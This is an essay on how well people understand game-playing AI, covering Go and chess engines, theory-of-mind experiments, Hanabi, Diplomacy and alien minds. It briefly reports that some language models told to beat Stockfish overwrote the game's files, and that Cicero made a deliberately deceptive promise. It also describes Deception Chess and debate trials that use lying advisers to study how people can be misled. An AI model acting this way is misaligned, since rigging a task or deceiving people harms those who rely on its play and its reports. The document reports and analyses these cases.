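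The team applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016 to 2019, and has since stayed above its earlier level. In the middlegame, recent professionals come close to Leela Zero's level of tension.

Cerioli and colleagues interpret the rise as a change in strategy that players learned from AI. The peak fits this well, but the rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They point out that programs using Monte Carlo tree search had appeared shortly before the rise began, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to adopt their style. Something else probably started the trend, and AI may then have strengthened it.

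Games can have similar tension even when the players think differently. Random moves produce more tension than professional play because they leave weak stones all over the board. Beginners produce even more because they start fights everywhere and can't finish them. Tension falls as amateurs get stronger, so a high score can come from either strong or weak play.

The team therefore also compared how far apart successive moves were and how many stones players captured. On these two measures, recent professionals are close to engines and far from beginners. But they became more like engines mainly by capturing more stones. Recent professionals play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with the opponent's stones, whereas engines from computer tournaments do the opposite.

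Mistakes are more informative. In balanced positions, professionals make more errors as fights build up towards the end of the middle game, while the tournament engines' error rate seems to stay low. Professionals have apparently become more willing to enter complicated positions, but they still handle them less well than engines do. Copying openings could produce this pattern, because a player who memorises an opening that leaves three groups unsettled will get a tense middle game whether or not she knows how to play it.

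### How players describe training with AI

Lee Sedol said after his match that AlphaGo's moves made him wonder whether the moves he had always known were the right ones, and that he needed to study more. Professionals did not yet have engines of their own.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* describes constantly having to resist the temptation to stop thinking while studying with an engine, because the answer is already on the screen. The author once met an old acquaintance online who had climbed to the server's highest rank and explained in detail how studying with AI had made this possible. The acquaintance's game records showed that he was cheating in every game. The author thinks some cheaters sincerely believe they are still choosing their own moves.

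The author also knows players who have clearly improved by using AI, and is trying to find out what they do differently. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that players can't easily judge how much they have learned from an engine. Recognising a good move while the analysis is on the screen feels a lot like being able to find it.

### Commentators who don't mention the engine

Commentators have to explain games in public, often with an engine's evaluation beside the board. In *When AI Becomes Routine*, Kwak (2026) studied how Korean commentators talk about these engines, collecting about 1,900 hours of YouTube footage. The 609 videos date from 2016 to 2025 and come from television channels and professionals' own channels.

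In a sample of 54 television broadcasts from 2021 onwards, a win-rate graph was on screen about 98% of the time. Yet only 2.63% of the commentators' sentences mentioned AI, a particular engine, or AI output such as a win rate or a lead of "1.6 points". Kwak used strict rules to avoid counting other uses of these words, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

Over time, commentators named the AI less often and increasingly quoted its numbers without attribution. A commentator who says only that White leads by 1.6 points presents the engine's estimate as a fact about the game.

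Kwak reads this as a sign that AI has become an ordinary part of Go, and that commentators no longer treat its judgement as foreign, much as weather presenters rarely mention the computer models behind a forecast. But he accepts that commentators may not mention the graph simply because viewers can already see it, and we can't tell from the commentators' words alone which explanation is right.

The graph was already on screen about 87% of the time in six broadcasts from 2018 to 2020, so its arrival can't explain the later change in wording. But commentators may have needed a few years to get used to not mentioning it.

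Neither explanation implies that commentators understand the engine. Suppose the graph drops after a move and the commentator explains that the move left a group too weak. Her explanation may be sound and entirely her own, but she learned from the graph that the move needed explaining, and without it she might have praised the move. Broadcasters could test whether commentators rely on the graph in this way by showing it only to viewers.

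### Telling understanding from copying

Researchers could improve on the memorisation tests using existing game records. They could look for the first move in a corner that had not been played there in any earlier game, rather than the point when the whole board became new, and check whether professionals answer such moves better now than they did before 2017. Checking the moves against engine games as well would rule out most of those that players could have learned from analysis at home.

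Many joseki work only if a ladder favours one side, and a single stone on the far side of the board can reverse the ladder. Researchers could test players' understanding by showing them a familiar corner with such a stone added. Someone who has only memorised the sequence will play it anyway, while someone who knows why it works will choose another move. Because nearly all professionals now train with engines, the fairest comparison would use amateurs, randomly assigning half to study engine analysis and half to study human commentary.

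A player can understand Go better without understanding the engine. To test whether players understand the engine, researchers could ask them to predict its next move and how far its win rate would fall if it had to play a different one. The most useful positions are those where the player would choose a different move from the engine, because in other positions she can predict its move by simply choosing her own.

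The positions should also include some that the engine gets wrong. When a large loop of stones is surrounded, a good player would save it, but should predict that an older version of KataGo will play elsewhere. A player who had learned only from KataGo's good moves would expect it to save the loop.

Researchers can test whether a player understands an engine's move by checking whether her explanation helps other people. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters no explanations, but a follow-up could ask a professional who has studied an engine's move to write down why it works. One group of students would get the move and her explanation, and another would get only the move. Both groups would then face new positions, including some that look almost the same as the original but in which the idea fails. If the professional had understood the idea, the students who read her explanation should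 be better at recognising when not to use it.

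## What do these games leave out of a mind?

A player who passed all of those tests would understand an engine only as a player of chess or Go. Both games are unusually easy settings for meeting another mind. The whole position is visible, everyone knows the aim, the rules define every possible move, and nobody has to speak. Each of these features removes something that people normally have to work out about each other.

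### Nothing happens out of sight

Psychologists often test theory of mind by checking whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. In the best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. The child knows the marble is in the box and has to set that knowledge aside to answer "in the basket". Most children can do this from about the age of four.

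Nobody can pose this false-belief test in ordinary chess or Go, because both players see every move. KataGo's mistakes about loops may look similar to Sally's, but Pelrine could predict those mistakes only after studying games that KataGo had lost. Anyone who knows what Sally saw can predict her mistake without having seen her make one.

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues gave a version of the test to a neural network called ToMnet. It had to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents in small mazes. Each agent preferred one of four coloured objects but had to reach a star before collecting it. The agents saw only the 5-by-5 area around them, but they remembered what they had seen. When an agent reached the star, the objects had a one-in-ten chance of swapping places.

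ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including swaps that the agent couldn't see. It also included four earlier episodes with the same agent, but didn't state how far agents could see. In the test, the researchers moved an agent past its favourite object to a star and then swapped the objects. The agent became much less likely to turn back if the swap happened within two squares of it, but after a more distant swap it turned back as usual, towards an object that was no longer there.

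ToMnet predicted this pattern even when it had trained only on mazes in which objects never swapped. It was less precise about what the agents could see, and predicted that distant swaps would affect them slightly.

ToMnet might have represented the agents' beliefs, or it might have learned only that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next move. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) point out that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is reasoning about other minds or giving a learned response. Someone may open a door for a colleague after considering what the colleague wants, or out of habit.

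Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained agents to report where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports. But the reports played no part in the agents' choice of moves, just as KataGo's ownership map plays no part in its choice. The method also needs such reports for training, and people rarely have them for each other.

Poker does hide information, so a player has to infer what an opponent holds from how they bet. Suppose there is \$100 in the pot and a player bets another \$100, either with a hand that is sure to win or as a bluff. The opponent can pay \$100 for a chance to win \$200. If a fraction $q$ of such bets are bluffs, the average gain from paying is:

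$$200q - 100(1 - q)$$

This is zero when $q$ is one third. A program that bluffs with one in three of its bets therefore leaves its opponent no profitable response, and it can do this without estimating what that particular opponent believes.

In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat strong professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player poker, winning about five times the standard opening bet per 100 hands. It bluffed regularly but didn't adapt to its opponents' habits. A program can therefore bluff well without modelling its opponents, even though bluffing looks like a clear case of manipulating someone else's beliefs.

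### Everyone knows the aim

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested whether ToMnet could infer an agent's goal. Most of the agents received a small penalty for each step, but for a fifth of them the penalty was so large that they generally took the nearest object. If an agent had once passed up nearer objects for a distant one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere in the maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted only that it would take something close by.

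The effort an agent makes is evidence of how much it wants something. Chess offers little such evidence, because moving a rook across the board takes no more effort than pushing a pawn. People rarely have to work out what an engine wants, so their success in understanding engines shows little about whether they could do so. When they had to work out what AlphaGo wanted in its endgames, many commentators assumed the wrong aim. The explanation that AlphaGo wanted only to win came from knowing what DeepMind had rewarded it for.

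ToMnet's training also made its task easier, because every agent in the training data sought one of the same four objects. The proof about Stockfish's possible aims implies that ToMnet could not have learned this restriction from behaviour alone.

### Every possible act is on a list

In a typical chess position, a person who can't predict an engine's move can still list every move it could make. The language models that Palisade Research told to beat Stockfish had options besides chess moves, because they could also run commands on the computer. Fortune (2025) reports that some used Stockfish to choose their moves, while others overwrote the game's files.

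A commentator who gave every legal move a probability would have missed the possibility of rewriting the files. Predicting an unfamiliar agent outside a game includes working out what actions it could take, and chess players get no practice at this with engines. Skill at predicting Stockfish's next move is therefore weak evidence that someone could foresee what a less restricted machine would do.

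### Nobody has to speak

An engine can win at chess even if nobody understands it, but in the card game Hanabi, a player whom nobody understands makes the whole team lose. The players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. They can give only a limited number of hints about a card's colour or number, so a partner has to work out why a player gave each hint.

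Hengyuan Hu and colleagues reported in 2020 that programs trained by self-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, scored about 24 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves. When they paired programs from separate training runs, the average score fell below 3, because each program had developed conventions for what hints meant that its partner hadn't learned. Chess engines from separate training runs can play each other without this problem, so a chess rating doesn't measure whether an engine could make itself understood.

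Hanabi players all want the same thing, so they have no reason to lie. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's program Cicero, which negotiates in ordinary English, ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an online league in 2022.

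Cicero bases its messages on the moves it currently plans for itself and expects from the other player. It keeps recalculating those plans, so a broken promise may have been sincere when Cicero made it. Researchers can check by comparing the promise with the plan behind it. Meta's team described Cicero as largely honest. But Peter Park and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it had agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone did so. A change of plan can't explain that promise, because the agreement with Germany came first.

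### Taking advice from players who may be lying

Chess players can add conversation to the game. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) describes a trial in which a weak player, Alex, faced a computer with help from three stronger players. One adviser was honest and the other two were trying to make him lose. Alex knew this but didn't know which adviser was honest. The trial was meant to imitate a person relying on advice from AI systems that know more than the person does and may not be trustworthy.

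Alex won after two and a half hours. Alex's rating was roughly 850, the advisers' about 1550 and the computer's probably about 1250. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 0.09 points per game.

Alex was still wrong about the advisers, and thought there was a 70% chance that a liar who calls himself aphyer was honest. Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the computer played so badly that the game was nearly over before he could. At move 21, aphyer made up a danger to Alex's queen to steer Alex away from what aphyer thought was the best move. The danger turned out to be real, and the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake that the honest adviser had recommended. Later, the honest adviser proposed a good pawn move, but nobody accepted it because it looked so much like a trick.

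Alex mostly judged the moves rather than the people suggesting them. *Deception Chess* includes his comment that recognising a good move was much easier than finding one. Judging the moves worked with a moderate gap in skill, a weak computer opponent and one liar who was holding back.

In a second game, the weaker player was new to chess, his advisers were rated about 1900, and he lost. Short of time, he made the decisive mistake of capturing a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser called the capture a terrible blunder. After the game he correctly identified both liars, and said he was sure about the one who had recommended the capture. The player who won the first game, by contrast, had misjudged his advisers.

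*AI debate* describes a related trial in which one person played the parts of two AIs, one honest and one deceptive, and a club-level player questioned both about a single position. The player tried to catch them out by pretending to trust neither and asking about two moves of his own. He ended up 75% confident in the deceptive AI and chose its move, which turned a winning position into a losing one. Either of the moves he had mentioned as a bluff would have left the game level. Even after seeing the computer's analysis, he couldn't understand why his chosen move lost, and he said he would never have found the answer in a real game.

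These three trials were amateur and had few players, and the advisers were people. Still, they show why good advice is poor evidence of good motives, since a patient liar recommends the same moves as an honest adviser until he betrays the player.

Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023) explain in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* that learners protect themselves from ignorant or malicious teachers by comparing what they hear with what they already know. Even young children do this. They rate an adult who demonstrates only one of a toy's several functions as less helpful than one who demonstrates them all. But the children in these studies knew what the toy could do. A weak chess player often lacks the equivalent knowledge of the game, and the stronger the adviser, the less of the advice the player can check.

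### Would an alien think like us?

A superior mind would be easier to understand if every intelligence had to think in broadly similar ways. Minsky (1985), one of the founders of AI research, gave two arguments for this view in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, but he called them very weak and assumed that the aliens wanted to cooperate.

One of Minsky's arguments was that any creature that solves hard problems has limited time, space and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. It also has to break large problems into smaller ones and remember what worked. Minsky could see no alternative to these methods that would be as easy to evolve.

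Minsky's other argument was that simple ideas have few close alternatives. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, had examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. Those that did anything interesting all did the same thing, a form of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will find ordinary arithmetic long before it finds a workable alternative.

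It is also hard to change arithmetic only slightly. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4 and decides that two plus two is 5. Then 5, 7 and 9 all have to be even. Once all the sums work again, the result is ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers.

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour doesn't determine goals, is more pessimistic. He suggests that even a clever and well-informed observer might be unable to learn an alien theory of mind in a reasonable time. In his example, an alien belongs to a species whose members, roughly speaking, mean what they say in public when they are emotional, but not what they say calmly in private. She studies people and concludes that they behave the same way.

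She finds plenty of evidence. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and obey them, so she decides that the praise is sincere. If we calmly explain her mistake, we are using the kind of speech she has learned to ignore. If we make an emotional speech about it in public, other people contradict us and we sound unnatural. She then adds a rule that public speeches expressing private opinions are insincere too. This rule is roughly true of our speeches, but it makes her misunderstanding worse. We may not notice, because she agrees with us politely in private and thinks we know she doesn't mean it.

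Readers of the story suggested ways out:

- The alien could choose a fact that people have reason to lie about and check whether their public or private statements match it. This would work for facts, but she could still believe that people reveal their values only in public.
- She could ignore what people say and watch what they trade or how they use energy. But then she would need to know which opportunities they had noticed. Ants like sugar, yet they don't all set off for a spill they haven't found.
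- She should be much less confident about a species so unlike her own. Armstrong replied that her predictions of human behaviour might be better than ours.

Armstrong's reply to the last objection distinguishes prediction from understanding. The alien might correctly predict that people will flatter a king and still be wrong about whether they admire him.

Minsky and Armstrong disagree less than they seem to. Minsky accepted that complicated ideas can have many alternatives, and that communication might fail with aliens whose concerns had moved far beyond ours. Conventions about when to speak sincerely could easily have developed differently. People and aliens might agree about arithmetic and the price of fuel but still misread each other's promises.

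### What engines can add to the dispute

AlphaZero gives Minsky some support. It and human players seem to have reached some of the same ideas because they worked on the same problem, and material, a simple idea, showed up in AlphaZero's evaluations before king safety did.

KataGo is a more awkward case for him, because its trouble with loops may be a failure to count. If Wu's explanation is right, counting each empty point only once was much harder for its network than it would be for a person. How simple an idea is may therefore depend on the machinery, and aliens with different brains might start with different ideas.

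Neither engine is a good substitute for an alien, because people invented the games, designed the networks and chose what training would reward. These choices may partly explain the agreement between AlphaZero and chess masters, although AlphaZero trained without human games and so could not have copied the masters directly.

We learn even less from the engines about Armstrong's worry. They have no conventions about sincerity, and people can look up what the engines' trainers rewarded. Armstrong's alien had no comparable way to find out when people meant what they said.

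### Methods from research on infants and animals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in a lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study minds that can't explain themselves. Her account of the lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, begins with a warning about human bias, using the example of a monkey's grin, which looks happy to us but is a sign of terror.

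Her main recommendation is to look for other explanations and design experiments that could rule them out. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. He did so even when his trainer was absent, and an official investigation in 1904 found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then discovered that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

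Research on infants shows how long this process can take. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and most then reached for the helper. In 2012 another team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only when it had received help. When the team made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it. The original team disputed this, but a 2024 repetition of the study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

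Mitchell also separates what a system can do from what it shows in a particular test. Young babies may fail to search for a hidden toy because they can't coordinate the movements, even if they know the toy is still there. Such errors can lead researchers to underestimate a mind. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) likewise warns that tests designed for people can lead researchers to underestimate AI systems as well as overestimate them.

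Some engine research already works this way. Wu's edited loop positions served as controls, and the forgotten puzzles showed that Leela's network could do more than its moves revealed.

Researchers could use the same methods to add a false-belief test to chess. In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. Suppose an engine sees the enemy queen, and the queen then moves away unseen. A person who can see the whole board is asked to predict whether the engine will still attack the queen's old square. As a control, the researchers would repeat the position but let the engine see the queen move. Someone who was tracking what information the engine had would change their prediction, while someone who simply expected engines to attack queens wherever they last stood would not.
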